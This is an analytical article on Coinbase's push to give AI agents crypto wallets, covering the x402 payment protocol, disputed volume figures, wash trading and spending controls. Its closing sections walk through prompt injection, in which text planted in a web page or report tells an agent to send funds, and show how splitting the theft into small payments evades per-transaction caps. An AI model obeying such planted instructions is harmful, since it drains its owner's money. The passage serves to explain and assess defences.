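# Coinbase's case for giving AI agents crypto wallets

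## What does Coinbase claim, and is it true that AI agents cannot have bank accounts?

Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, sells tools that let AI agents hold and spend digital money. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, for example by calling online services, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Since August 2024, the company and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, have repeatedly defended these tools by arguing that an agent cannot get a bank account but can get a crypto wallet, so it should pay in crypto.

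A crypto wallet is software that stores or gives access to a private key and signs payments with it. The key is a secret number that authorises payments from a crypto address, and anyone who can use it can spend the money. The payments discussed here are mostly in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Coinbase favours USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. These payments are onchain, meaning that a blockchain, a shared public ledger, records and settles them. Coinbase created a low-fee blockchain called Base on top of the Ethereum network.

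On Base, a program can create its own private key without anyone issuing it. The key is a random number of 256 binary digits, and a fixed formula turns it into the matching public address. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so two programs will practically never pick the same one, and nobody has to keep a register of them. When a payment comes in, computers on the network check that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough money, but they don't check who or what signed. Banks, like other financial firms, have a duty to establish who their customers are, known as KYC ("know your customer"). In practice, this means that anyone opening an account has to supply a name, an official number and documents.

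### Armstrong's claim, from 2023 to 2026

The earliest version of the claim, in Decrypt's *Coinbase CEO* (2023), does not mention banks. In that interview, dated 2 December, Armstrong found it hard to imagine agents "paying each other with Visa" and expected them to use "a digitally native currency like crypto". He was guessing at what would suit agents, and gave no reason why they could not use Visa.

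Armstrong brought up bank accounts on 30 August 2024, when he announced on X that one AI agent had paid another through Coinbase. The buyer used crypto tokens to buy AI tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets," he wrote, as PYMNTS quotes him, adding that payments in USDC on Base were "instant, global, and free". *First ‘AI to AI’ Crypto Payments Now Underway* (Rokhy, 2024) gives more of the thread. In it, Armstrong complained that an agent left alone for a few hours or days gets no useful work done, partly because it has no credit card for Amazon's cloud service, can't book its user's flight and can't get past the paywall around a scientific article.

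The payment is weak evidence. Armstrong gave few details about it, as DailyAI's *Coinbase CEO reveals first AI-to-AI crypto transaction* noted, and The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* wrongly described it as the first crypto transaction ever to take place without humans, rather than Coinbase's first. Within two weeks, Coinbase was nonetheless using the line that AI agents cannot have bank accounts in its marketing. Its *Empowering AI agents with programmable MPC Wallets* (2024) credited the line to Yuga Cohler, one of its engineering managers, inferred that crypto would supply the "financial rails" for AI, and tied the work to the company's goal of bringing a billion users onchain.

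Armstrong brought up KYC later, at a Goldman Sachs summit. He said agents would use stablecoins "because they can't get a credit card or bank account opened themselves", and blamed financial regulations that require KYC checks. Basu (2026) quotes him in *Coinbase CEO Says Banking Rules Aren’t Built for AI*, an article of 5 March 2026 that says he spoke on "Wednesday", as if the talk had just happened. But Goldman Sachs' page for the session, *Brian Armstrong*, dates the recording to 16 October 2025.

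On 9 March 2026, Armstrong wrote on X that agents making transactions would very soon outnumber humans. He added, "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," and then, "Think about it." Kennedy's *When AI agents start making payments* quotes only those words and discusses KYC at length as her own analysis. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) attributes to the post a "specific" argument that agents fail KYC requirements, and Asianet Newsable also attributes that reasoning to Armstrong, but neither quotes him saying so. Judging by his Goldman Sachs talk, he seems to hold that view, but he did not state it in the post.

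In late July 2026, Coinbase's CEO returned to the subject on X, writing that agents would eventually transact "far more per day than all humans combined", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*. He said they could not open a bank account or wait three days for a wire transfer. Much of the case depends on the complaint about speed, which is separate from the question of who may be a bank's customer.

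### The argument, premise by premise

Armstrong's versions run to a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI agents need to buy things in order to be useful.
2. Banks cannot take agents as customers.
3. Crypto wallets have no such bar.
4. Therefore agents should hold wallets and pay onchain.

The least disputable part of Coinbase's case is that agents need to buy things. Many of the jobs people might delegate, from booking travel to pulling figures out of a paid database, involve a payment. OODA Loop's *Coinbase rolls out AI tool to ‘give any agent a wallet’* quotes a February 2026 post in which two Coinbase developers, Erik Reppel and Josh Nickerson, wrote that agents "hit a wall" at that point. But an agent can use a paid service without holding any money. Lincoln Murr, who leads AI work at Coinbase's developer platform, described the usual method in a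 2025 conversation, American Banker's *A Futuristic Fireside Chat on Agentic AI, Crypto and Self-Driving Cars*. A person signs up with a company such as OpenAI, funds the account with a debit card and gives the agent an access key. Murr presented this as a nuisance, and it surely is one for an agent that deals with dozens of unfamiliar sellers, but a software project that uses the same few services every month only needs someone to set up each account once.

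It is true that an AI agent cannot itself be a bank's customer. Opening an account means entering into a contract, and software is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe a debt or be sued. Kennedy, who edits a payments trade publication, writes that agents cannot sign contracts or accept legal liability, while KYC is based on the assumption that a person, or at least a company, is behind every transaction. Murr said that an agent has no social security number to put on the application. Giving it one would not help much, because the bank would still have nobody to hold to the agreement.

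However, the operator of a bank account does not have to be the bank's customer. A company is a legal person and can have an account, but it acts through the people and systems it authorises, such as a bookkeeper who prepares transfers or payroll software that sends out wages. The bookkeeper is not the bank's customer, and the payroll software does not need money of its own. An AI agent can operate a company's account in the same way.

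### Meow's agent banking as a test case

Meow Technologies, a financial technology company in San Francisco, has sold that arrangement since 8 April 2026. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) describes a service in which an agent opens a business account, issues cards and sends payments, "with no human required to initiate any action". Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), describes the service in more detail in *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* and explains where a human is still needed.

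The agent signs up with an email address, fetches the passcode that Meow sends to the user's inbox, asks the user for the company's name, industry and ownership, and submits the answers. It then sends a link to a human owner of the business, who uses it to give Plaid, an identity-checking service, a social security number, a photo of a driving licence and a selfie. Meow waits until Plaid has cleared the owner before issuing the agent an access key for the account (a password for Meow's software, unrelated to a crypto key). By default, the agent can then read balances and prepare transfers, but a person must approve each transfer before any money moves. An owner who accepts the risk can switch on full autonomy, which lets the agent send money by itself within preset limits on amounts and recipients.

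Arvanaghi, describing his own product, Meow, complains that competing business banking services such as Mercury, Brex, Rho and Slash still require a person to complete the account set-up. But he also writes that on Slash the agent executes transactions once a person has set up the account. So even according to a competitor, agents did not need Meow to spend from a bank account.

Whether agents "can't open a bank account" therefore depends on whether Armstrong means owning an account or using one. If he means that an agent cannot be the bank's customer in its own name, he is right. At Meow, for example, the business is the customer, and its human owner passes the identity check. If he means that an agent cannot use an account, he has been wrong since at least April 2026. His wording suggests ownership. At Goldman Sachs he said that agents cannot get an account opened "themselves", and in Molly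 O'Shea's interview *Brian Armstrong* (2026) he said that they cannot open one "for themselves". But his examples, a plane ticket and an Amazon bill, suggest use, because each involves a person who needs to fly or run a website and who presumably has a bank account.

### Do wallets really have no such bar?

A program can generate a private key without showing identification. Armstrong wrote in March 2026 that an agent can "own" a wallet, but this is doubtful. If the law does not count software as a person, software can own neither a bank account nor USDC. The key gives the agent control of the money, but a court would presumably assign ownership to some person or company. The difference between the two systems is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests, because it lies in whether an owner must be identified first. A bank requires this before it opens an account, while a blockchain wallet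 can be created without it.

A new wallet is also empty, so somebody has to send it crypto. People commonly buy crypto with ordinary money at an exchange, and exchanges have KYC duties too. In Stripe's *When AI starts spending*, a conversation from 2026, Dan Romero of the blockchain company Tempo called funding the agent "the classic problem". Coinbase's chief business officer, Shan Aggarwal, agreed. He said every customer of Coinbase's exchange has historically had to complete KYC, though he expects this to "look very different" once agents do more of the trading.

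Coinbase itself sells both arrangements. In the company video *The financial platform for the AI era* (2026), Armstrong presented a product that connects an agent to its user's existing Coinbase account, and separate tools that give agents "their own financial accounts". With the first, a human is the customer and the agent operates the account, much as with Meow.

### What follows for the conclusion

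If Armstrong means that AI agents cannot own bank accounts, his conclusion follows only for agents with no person or company behind them. Murr expects such agents to appear, "fully autonomous" and "entirely economically independent". They could have a wallet but not a bank account, so the argument works for them, whatever one thinks of money with no accountable owner. An agent that works for somebody doesn't need to be a bank's customer, because its user can be. If Armstrong means that agents cannot use bank accounts, his premise is false and doesn't support his conclusion. Under either reading, an ordinary agent's user can choose a bank account, a card or a wallet depending on the purchase.

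Coinbase does have practical arguments like this, and they are better than the one about bank accounts. Murr said that even if agents had accounts, a bank transfer could take several days and a wire could cost something like $50, whereas a stablecoin payment settles immediately, anywhere. This comparison somewhat overstates crypto's advantage, because hardly anyone pays for a web service by wire. The more relevant comparison is with card payments, which a seller can authorise in seconds. Agents' USDC payments on Base were free, but Murr explained that this was because Coinbase was subsidising the fees.

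Cards are poorly suited to very small payments because their fees usually include a fixed amount that can exceed the price of the purchase. Aggarwal's example is an agent that compiles a report on a company's shares and pays a few cents for each piece of data from providers such as Bloomberg. This seems to be the strongest case for paying onchain, and it doesn't depend on whether agents can have bank accounts.

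Aggarwal told Romero that stablecoins "are not a replacement" for cards. He thinks expensive purchases belong on a card because the buyer has fraud protection and can get the payment reversed, and he expects cards to remain the default when agents shop online. By that reasoning, the flight and hotel in Armstrong's August 2024 thread would be card purchases. Card companies have also started to support payments by agents. The Next Web reports that Mastercard launched a programme called Agent Pay in April 2025, and Arvanaghi mentions a firm that issues prepaid virtual Visa cards for agents to use on single tasks. Armstrong's remark that agents have no credit card is therefore less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2024.

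### Coinbase's stake in the answer

Coinbase stands to earn from most parts of the system it recommends. In O'Shea's interview, Armstrong described a "full stack" for agents that includes USDC, Base and x402, an open protocol Coinbase started for payments between programs and websites. Coinbase receives a share of the income Circle earns on the dollars backing USDC, and it collects fees on Base. In the third quarter of 2026, stablecoins brought in $307 million, about 25 per cent of Coinbase's $1,215.6 million in revenue, according to 品傳媒's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the company's filing. Revenue from trading, its older business, fell 44 per cent from a year earlier to $590.2 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the stablecoin income to record average USDC balances.

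Agents probably account for little of that income. Aggarwal said that the vast majority of the stablecoin supply still serves crypto trading and lending, and The Block's *Coinbase calls AI payments its 'most high-conviction bet'* (2026) describes the growth in agent payments as "arguably muted". Coinbase's interest lies in the growth it hopes for. In March 2026, with the crypto downturn hurting the company's core business, Aggarwal called agent payments "one of our top priorities as a company", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Bets on AI Agents to Power Payments Growth*, which cites The Information. This interest doesn't make Coinbase's argument wrong, but it is a reason to notice that the company's slogan leaves out the bank account an agent's user already has.

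Armstrong came closest to replying in a post of late July 2026, aimed at people who advise crypto firms to switch to AI. He wrote that crypto is a general-purpose technology: "It's infrastructure, the same way electricity or the ..." If so, Coinbase's profits are no more an objection to crypto than a power company's profits are to electric light. But the comparison holds only if agents will depend on crypto as machines depend on electricity, which is in dispute while the agents' users can still use cards and bank accounts. Aggarwal was more relaxed, saying that Coinbase had made x402 open and that it would be "totally fine" if some other protocol suited agents better. Coinbase has also put some money into the banking side through its investment arm, Coinbase Ventures, which is one of Meow's backers.

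## How does an agent pay through Coinbase, and how much is paid this way?

In 2024, Coinbase released its first tools for agents, both意 for programmers: Based Agent, a template for setting up an agent with a crypto wallet, and AgentKit, a toolkit for adding a wallet to an agent of the programmer's own design. Agents could then send crypto, but websites had no common way to request payment from them until Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025.

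With Agentic Wallets, released in February 2026, programmers no longer had to build a wallet into an agent but could attach a ready-made one and run it from a terminal, a text window for typing commands. In May, Coinbase let people who already had a wallet on Base connect it to an AI assistant such as Claude. This tool, Base MCP, uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside services (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network*).

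Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June 2026, connects an assistant to a customer's account at the exchange. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a few cents for paywalled data and then trades on it. Since August, firms that use Coinbase Business, a service for small companies, have been able to take x402 payments from agents at their existing checkouts and receive USDC in their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026). Wallet MCP, the newest product, dates from November 2026 and, as its name indicates, uses the same Anthropic standard as Base MCP.

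### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants a market report that costs $0.14. The launch post for the protocol, Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, describes an exchange that runs roughly like this:

1. The agent asks the seller's web server for the report, much as a browser asks for a page.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required". The web's designers set this code aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used it. The reply states the price, the seller's address, and the token and blockchain the seller accepts.
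3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. Nothing has reached the blockchain yet.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain. Coinbase runs one, and so do other companies.
5. The USDC contract on Base moves 14 cents from the agent's address to the seller's, and the server delivers the report with a confirmation.

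The signature fixes the payer, the payee, the amount and the period in which the authorisation is valid, so the facilitator can't raise the price or send the money elsewhere. It also includes a number that works only once, so nobody can collect the same payment twice. The facilitator pays the network fee, so the agent needs no cryptocurrency besides its USDC and the seller receives the full 14 cents.

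*Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) announced version 2 of the protocol on 11 December 2025. Version 2 keeps this sequence but lets a wallet serve as a login, so a buyer who has already paid need not pay again at every request. Programs can find paid services automatically, sellers can choose the payee for each request, and the format can accommodate more blockchains and ordinary currencies. Version 2 also renames the part of the request that carries the signature from "X-PAYMENT" to "PAYMENT-SIGNATURE", according to x402's *Migration Guide*. Prices in USDC are written in millionths of a dollar, so the price of 80000 in a sample reply in x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog* means eight cents. The 14-cent report in the example would be priced at 140000.

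The protocol also has a payment type called "upto", under which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Few sellers offer it. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 25,163 services that Coinbase's public catalogue listed for Base in June 2026. Of the catalogue's services, 259 offered "upto", and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never made a transaction on Base.

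### What a 14-cent purchase costs

A typical American fee for an online card payment is 2.9 per cent plus $0.30. On a $0.14 report, that comes to 30.4 cents, so the seller would lose about 16 cents. The fee exceeds the price of anything cheaper than about 31 cents. When Coinbase launched x402, it said the network fee on blockchains like Base was one cent, or about 7 per cent of the report's price. That would still be too much for many agents' payments. The median payment on Base in August 2026 was about 0.6 cents, according to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain-data company Bitquery.

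Network fees have been well below a cent per payment. Ling and colleagues estimated that fees for 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a wider sample, was a tenth of a cent. Bitquery found that fees were roughly a fifth of a typical payment on Base, or about a tenth of a cent.

Armstrong called USDC payments on Base "free" in August 2024, meaning free to the user. Facilitators can pass the network fee on, and the largest one on Base began charging per payment on 1 January 2026. Ling and colleagues date the largest sustained fall in x402 payments to the same day. They don't attribute the whole fall to the charge, because some large operators were winding down at about that time, but the fall suggests that much of the earlier traffic depended on somebody else paying the fees.

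### How much money moves through x402

Published totals differ in the period and blockchains they cover and in which payments the analysts removed. Coinbase's count from late April 2026 appears on the blog of the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz. *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐* (채, 2026), a Korean news report, summarises a count that the trading firm Keyrock prepared with Coinbase and the agent platform Virtuals. Visa commissioned a count from the crypto-data firm Artemis, which removed payments it identified as tests or as wash trades, meaning payments people make to themselves to inflate a total. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) gives a count by TRM Labs, which traces crypto payments.

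| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, via BlockEden.xyz | Launch to late April 2026 | 165 million | about $50 million | $0.30 |
| Keyrock, via 채 | 12 months to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | Launch to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | about $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
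| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |

A few larger payments raise the means. Visa writes that the average x402 payment is "a fraction of a cent", but that doesn't fit its own totals, so Visa presumably means the median. The sums are tiny for a payment system. Roberts compares Keyrock's $73 million with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes in a year, or about $5 for every $1 million on Visa.

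Coinbase has also said that x402 handled more than $100 million in its first year, according to 채, citing the crypto-data site CoinMarketCap. That year ended in early May 2026, only days after Coinbase reported about $50 million. Payments are unlikely to have doubled in that time, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The gap is even wider for a single month. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from the protocol's website. Records from the blockchain-data company Allium showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an Artemis analyst filtered out wash trades. Levine is a partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, which invests in this industry and has little reason to understate the number.

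In July, OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, repeated the $24 million figure as the volume for "a recent 30-day period", together with 75 million payments. In August, Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions* gave $24.24 million and 75.41 million payments for "the past 30 days". A rolling total is unlikely to stay the same for so long, so it looks as though nobody had updated the website.

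Newer figures show more activity, but not how much of it is trade. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 14 October that the analytics company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 per cent were for less than ten cents. On the XRP Ledger, a separate blockchain, agents made eight million x402 payments in one month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026).

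Subtracting one of these totals from another would not reliably show growth. The Chainalysis figure is barely higher than the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues had counted by 23 June, yet Bitquery found 9.7 million payments on Base in August alone. Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for that month calls for even more caution, because it covers every USDC payment made with the kind of signature x402 uses, and 88 per cent of the money passed through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains.

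### Filtering out payments to oneself

Anyone who controls two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth at almost no cost, because the facilitator pays the network fee. They can also gain from doing so because, as Ling and colleagues point out, public rankings list x402 services by number of payments, and the promoters of several crypto tokens cite rising use as a selling point.

A wallet that pays itself is easy to spot. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Rings of wallets are harder to find because genuine agents are also automated and may also pay the same small price thousands of times. Ling and colleagues looked for rings by tracing where each buyer's money had come from and where the seller's takings went. An operator called lnpay, for example, had 337 wallets that started with $40 or $50 each.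 They made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting address, and 98 per cent of the takings went back to the wallet that had funded the 337. The payments cost the operator about $6,900.

By this method, 21 per cent of the payments on Base, accounting for 54 per cent of the value, were certainly fictitious. Another 64 per cent of payments passed between wallets in the same linked group. Some of these may be real sales, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. The remaining 15 per cent went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. They conclude that genuine trade over the nine months was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached independent sellers in Coinbase's catalogue, and $20.3 million. Even the upper figure is less than half of the headline value.

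Hodge uses simpler filters, removing wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This leaves $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. These rules will drop some honest new sellers, and a ring with hundreds of wallets, such as lnpay's, would apparently pass the ten-buyer test.

The launch of a token called PING set off the first surge in x402 payments in October 2025. Buyers paid through x402 to create units of the token. 채 reports estimates that PING accounted for about half of all x402 payments. That share can't be right for Base over the whole period to June 2026, because Ling and colleagues trace 65 per cent of the payments there to three other operations.

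### Why the ledger doesn't show whether the payer was an AI

A payment between strangers may not involve an AI. The blockchain records the addresses, the amount and the time, but not the web request that led to the payment. An AI agent that chooses a data source and pays for it therefore leaves the same kind of record as a short script that buys the same weather report every hour.

Hodge therefore looks for payers whose behaviour resembles an agent's, using two tests. To pass the looser one, a payer's payments must average less than a dollar and vary in amount. To pass the stricter one, the payer must also have been active over several months and either have paid more than one seller or be listed in ERC-8004, a public register of agents. Depending on the test, payers who pass account for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the filtered $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since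 May 2025.

These are guesses about what an agent looks like. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys one service repeatedly at a fixed price would count as a script. The register is also weak evidence. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that only 15 per cent of the agents registered on Base had a valid file and at least one live service.

Chainalysis is more optimistic about how wallets are being used. In late 2025, the typical wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the median gap had fallen to 18 minutes, and about 90 per cent of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work. That may be true, but an operator topping up a ring of its own wallets would produce the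 same pattern.

Some of the trade is real. Levine names Firecrawl, which charges programs $0.01 per query for the contents of web pages, and a service that sells contact data to sales teams' agents for pennies. Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that took ten or more payments in July 2026, and about three quarters of them were still trading in August. The median seller that month earned $2.50.

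### Cards, Stripe and purchases that may need a refund

x402's closest rival for small payments is the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026. It settled about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, by Visa's count. An agent using MPP can authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each, as the data company Dune explains. MPP can also take cards, through a specification that Visa contributed.

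Other systems are meant for ordinary shopping. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a person buy from a shop inside a chat with an AI assistant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a way to check that the user authorised the agent's purchase. Visa and Mastercard have programmes for agents that build on their existing fraud checks.

A card is usually the better choice for a purchase that may go wrong, as Coinbase's Aggarwal acknowledged at Stripe's event. A basic x402 payment is final once it settles, and the signature covers only the payment, not the quality of the goods, so a dissatisfied buyer has to ask the seller for a refund. But Visa concedes that the rules for disputed card payments assume a human buyer and one clear order, which may not exist when an agent makes thousands of purchases an hour.

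Stablecoin systems can hold a payment until the sale is complete. A separate Coinbase protocol for merchants does this on Base, and in August 2026 it processed 70 refunds and 168,506 authorised payments. Bitquery infers that buyers were satisfied, but its figures don't show how many asked for a refund and didn't get one. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents whose purchases arrive later.

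Cards can also handle small payments if the seller combines them into one bill. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, has tested this with crawlers, programs that collect web pages. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, describe a trial in which a crawler reads many pages and its owner pays the total by card or bank account at the end of the day. They proposed adding this kind of delayed payment to x402, without requiring a blockchain.

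If an agent bought 1,000 reports at $0.14 each from one seller, a single card payment of $140 would cost $4.36 in fees, or less than half a cent per report. That is cheaper than 1,000 separate payments at Coinbase's launch figure of one cent each, but more expensive than the same payments at the fees Base has actually charged. The seller has to trust the buyer until the bill arrives, and combining payments saves nothing when an agent buys once from a stranger. Paying onchain is most useful for those one-off purchases, which supports a narrower claim than "agents need crypto wallets".

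### The x402 Foundation

Cloudflare and Coinbase first announced the x402 Foundation as a joint project to promote the protocol. They later took it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 July that the x402 Foundation was operating, that Coinbase had finished contributing the protocol, and that 40 organisations had joined. Members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google, and several members also run systems that compete with x402.

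The move stops Coinbase from changing the standard as it pleases, so competitors can build on x402 with less fear that Coinbase will change the rules in its own favour. The foundation also says the protocol should support cards as well as stablecoins. But membership is a cheap way to follow a new standard, so it doesn't show that a company expects agents to pay in crypto.

Coinbase gave away little that earns it money. It still runs a facilitator and a catalogue of services. It also shares the income from USDC with Circle, and that stablecoin settled 99.6 per cent of the value TRM Labs counted.

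## Can the owner control what the agent spends?

An agent that can pay without asking is more useful, but its owner needs another way to stop it from overspending or paying the wrong people. Coinbase's answer has varied by product. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) complained in February that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". They offered autonomy with spending limits, and imagined an agent that moves its owner's money to a better investment at 3am without approval.

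In June, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents. The agent would operate "within limits you control", as if the customer had given it a gift card instead of a bank account. In The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026), Coinbase's Lincoln Murr said the safety features came partly from the fear of "what happens if your AI goes rogue". Coinbase's *Wallet MCP* describes the strictest product, in which the owner has to approve every payment, trade and signature.

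The dates don't fit with this being a retreat from autonomy. Coinbase was already offering programmers spending rules in June 2025, eight months before Agentic Wallets. Wallet MCP launched on 9 November, according to the AI-written Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026), but it appears to be Base MCP under a new name, since its set-up instructions still install an add-on called "base-mcp". Base MCP required the owner's approval from its launch in May, according to Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets*.

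Coinbase also offers both kinds of control for the same exchange account. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* reports that customers must approve each order placed through the ChatGPT plugin of 17 November, while a separate connection lets an agent trade without approval. These are mostly different products for different users, and the emphasis shifted as Coinbase began selling to ordinary customers as well as programmers. Even Wallet MCP may not always require approval, because Base's *Approval Mode* notes that "other modes may be added later".

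### What each safeguard does

In an Agentic Wallet, the private key sits in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that other programs on the same machine can't read. When the agent requests a payment, Coinbase's software checks the request against the wallet's rules, and then the secure hardware signs it. The key never appears in the text the AI model reads or writes, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it, but could still trick it into requesting a payment. The hardware will sign any request that satisfies the rules.

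The main rules are spending caps. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes one cap per transaction and another per session, both enforced before any money moves. The checks happen outside the model, so text that might persuade the model to ignore an instruction such as "never spend more than $5" can't bypass the caps.

Programmers who build their own agents on Coinbase's wallets can also restrict who gets paid. In *CDP Wallet Policies*, Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran (2025) explain that each rule in a policy accepts or rejects a transaction under stated conditions, and the software applies the first rule that matches. Their example accepts any payment of up to 1 ETH (ether, the currency of Ethereum), and payments of up to 2 ETH if the recipient is on an approved list. On its own, that policy would let an attacker empty the wallet 1 ETH at a time. A safer policy would accept only payments to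 recipients on the list.

Coinbase for Agents has a simpler safeguard. Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio, fund it with only what they are willing to risk, and give the agent access to nothing else. This is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it keeps the rest of the customer's money out of the agent's reach. However, isolated portfolios can hold only crypto bought outright. An agent that trades US futures has to use the customer's default portfolio, so the customer loses this protection for some of the riskier trades.

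### Is an Agentic Wallet really "self-custody"?

Self-custody ordinarily means that the user, not a company, has the final power to move the funds. Reppel and Nickerson say Agentic Wallets ensure "true self-custody", although the keys "remain in secure Coinbase infrastructure". The instructions for the terminal version also call it a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" and say the private keys stay with Coinbase.

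The label has some merit. Sealed hardware can be set up so that it signs only when the logged-in user asks, and the company running it cannot read the key. If Coinbase's hardware works that way, a Coinbase employee can't simply take the money, as a dishonest employee of an ordinary exchange might.

But the user still depends on Coinbase to sign. Coinbase screens each transfer and can block it before it reaches the blockchain, and an outage could presumably have the same effect. A user who can export the key and sign with other software can avoid both problems. Otherwise, the user can't move the funds without Coinbase. The skills Coinbase lists for the wallet include sending, trading and paying for services, but not exporting the key.

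The login is another weak point, because whoever can read the user's email can probably use the wallet. The user or the agent logs in with a one-time passcode sent by email. Many people give their AI assistants access to their email, and an agent with that access can fetch the passcode without the user. "Hosted wallet with user login" would be a more accurate description than "self-custody", at least for a user who can't export the key.

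### Which of the limits promised in June now exist?

When Coinbase for Agents launched, customers could isolate a portfolio but could not set detailed limits. Coinbase said they would "soon" be able to limit the size of each trade, what the agent could interact with and how much it could spend. It delivered most of this on 11 November, five months later.

Customers can now set a maximum for each order and another for all orders in the past 24 hours. A limit of zero stops the agent from placing orders. EconoTimes adds that customers can choose a loss threshold, after which the agent cannot trade until they switch trading back on. Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, where neither the agent nor a prompt can change them.

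But the owner has to set the limits. Without them, an agent can place orders of any size the account allows. The limits also don't cover closing a position, converting one currency to another or moving money between the owner's portfolios. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost more than the limit.

The promise about what an agent can interact with is only partly fulfilled. Customers can choose which tools and portfolios the agent may use, but it is less clear whether they can forbid whole classes of investment. Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, reported on 12 November that customers could choose product permissions. Six days later, EconoTimes reported that these permissions, including an option to turn off derivatives, were still to come and had no release date.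 The later report fits Coinbase's instructions, which describe permissions only for tools and portfolios.

The owner also has only partial control over spending on data. The agent cannot withdraw money from the Coinbase account, but it can make x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data providers that Coinbase has selected. A customer can tell the agent to spend no more than $1 on research, but Coinbase warns that this instruction "is not a server-enforced session spending limit". An agent that lost the instruction or was misled could exceed $1 through repeated payments, or even a single one, unless another account control stopped it.

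### What happens when someone misleads an agent with a $50 cap?

Prompt injection is text planted where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, responded to the launch of Agentic Wallets with a mock example, telling a "highly advanced AI designed to maximize returns" that the best investment is to send all its assets to her. A real attacker could hide something similar in a web page or a paid report.

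Suppose an agent has $400 in an Agentic Wallet, a cap of $50 per session and a cap of $5 per transaction. After spending $8 on market data, it reads a page with planted instructions to send the remaining $392 to an attacker. Coinbase's software blocks the payment because it exceeds both caps.

The attacker can get more by asking for smaller payments. The planted text could say that the full data set costs $5 per part. The agent could then make eight payments of $5 and one of $2 before the session cap stops it, leaving the attacker with $42 and the owner with $350. The same trick could take another $50 a day and empty the wallet in one more week if the agent runs once a day, each run counts as a new session, and the owner doesn't notice.

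The transaction cap saves the owner nothing in this example. It is more useful against a single large mistake, such as paying $40 for a 40-cent report. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much against a patient attacker, who could collect the same $42 in 300 payments of 14 cents.

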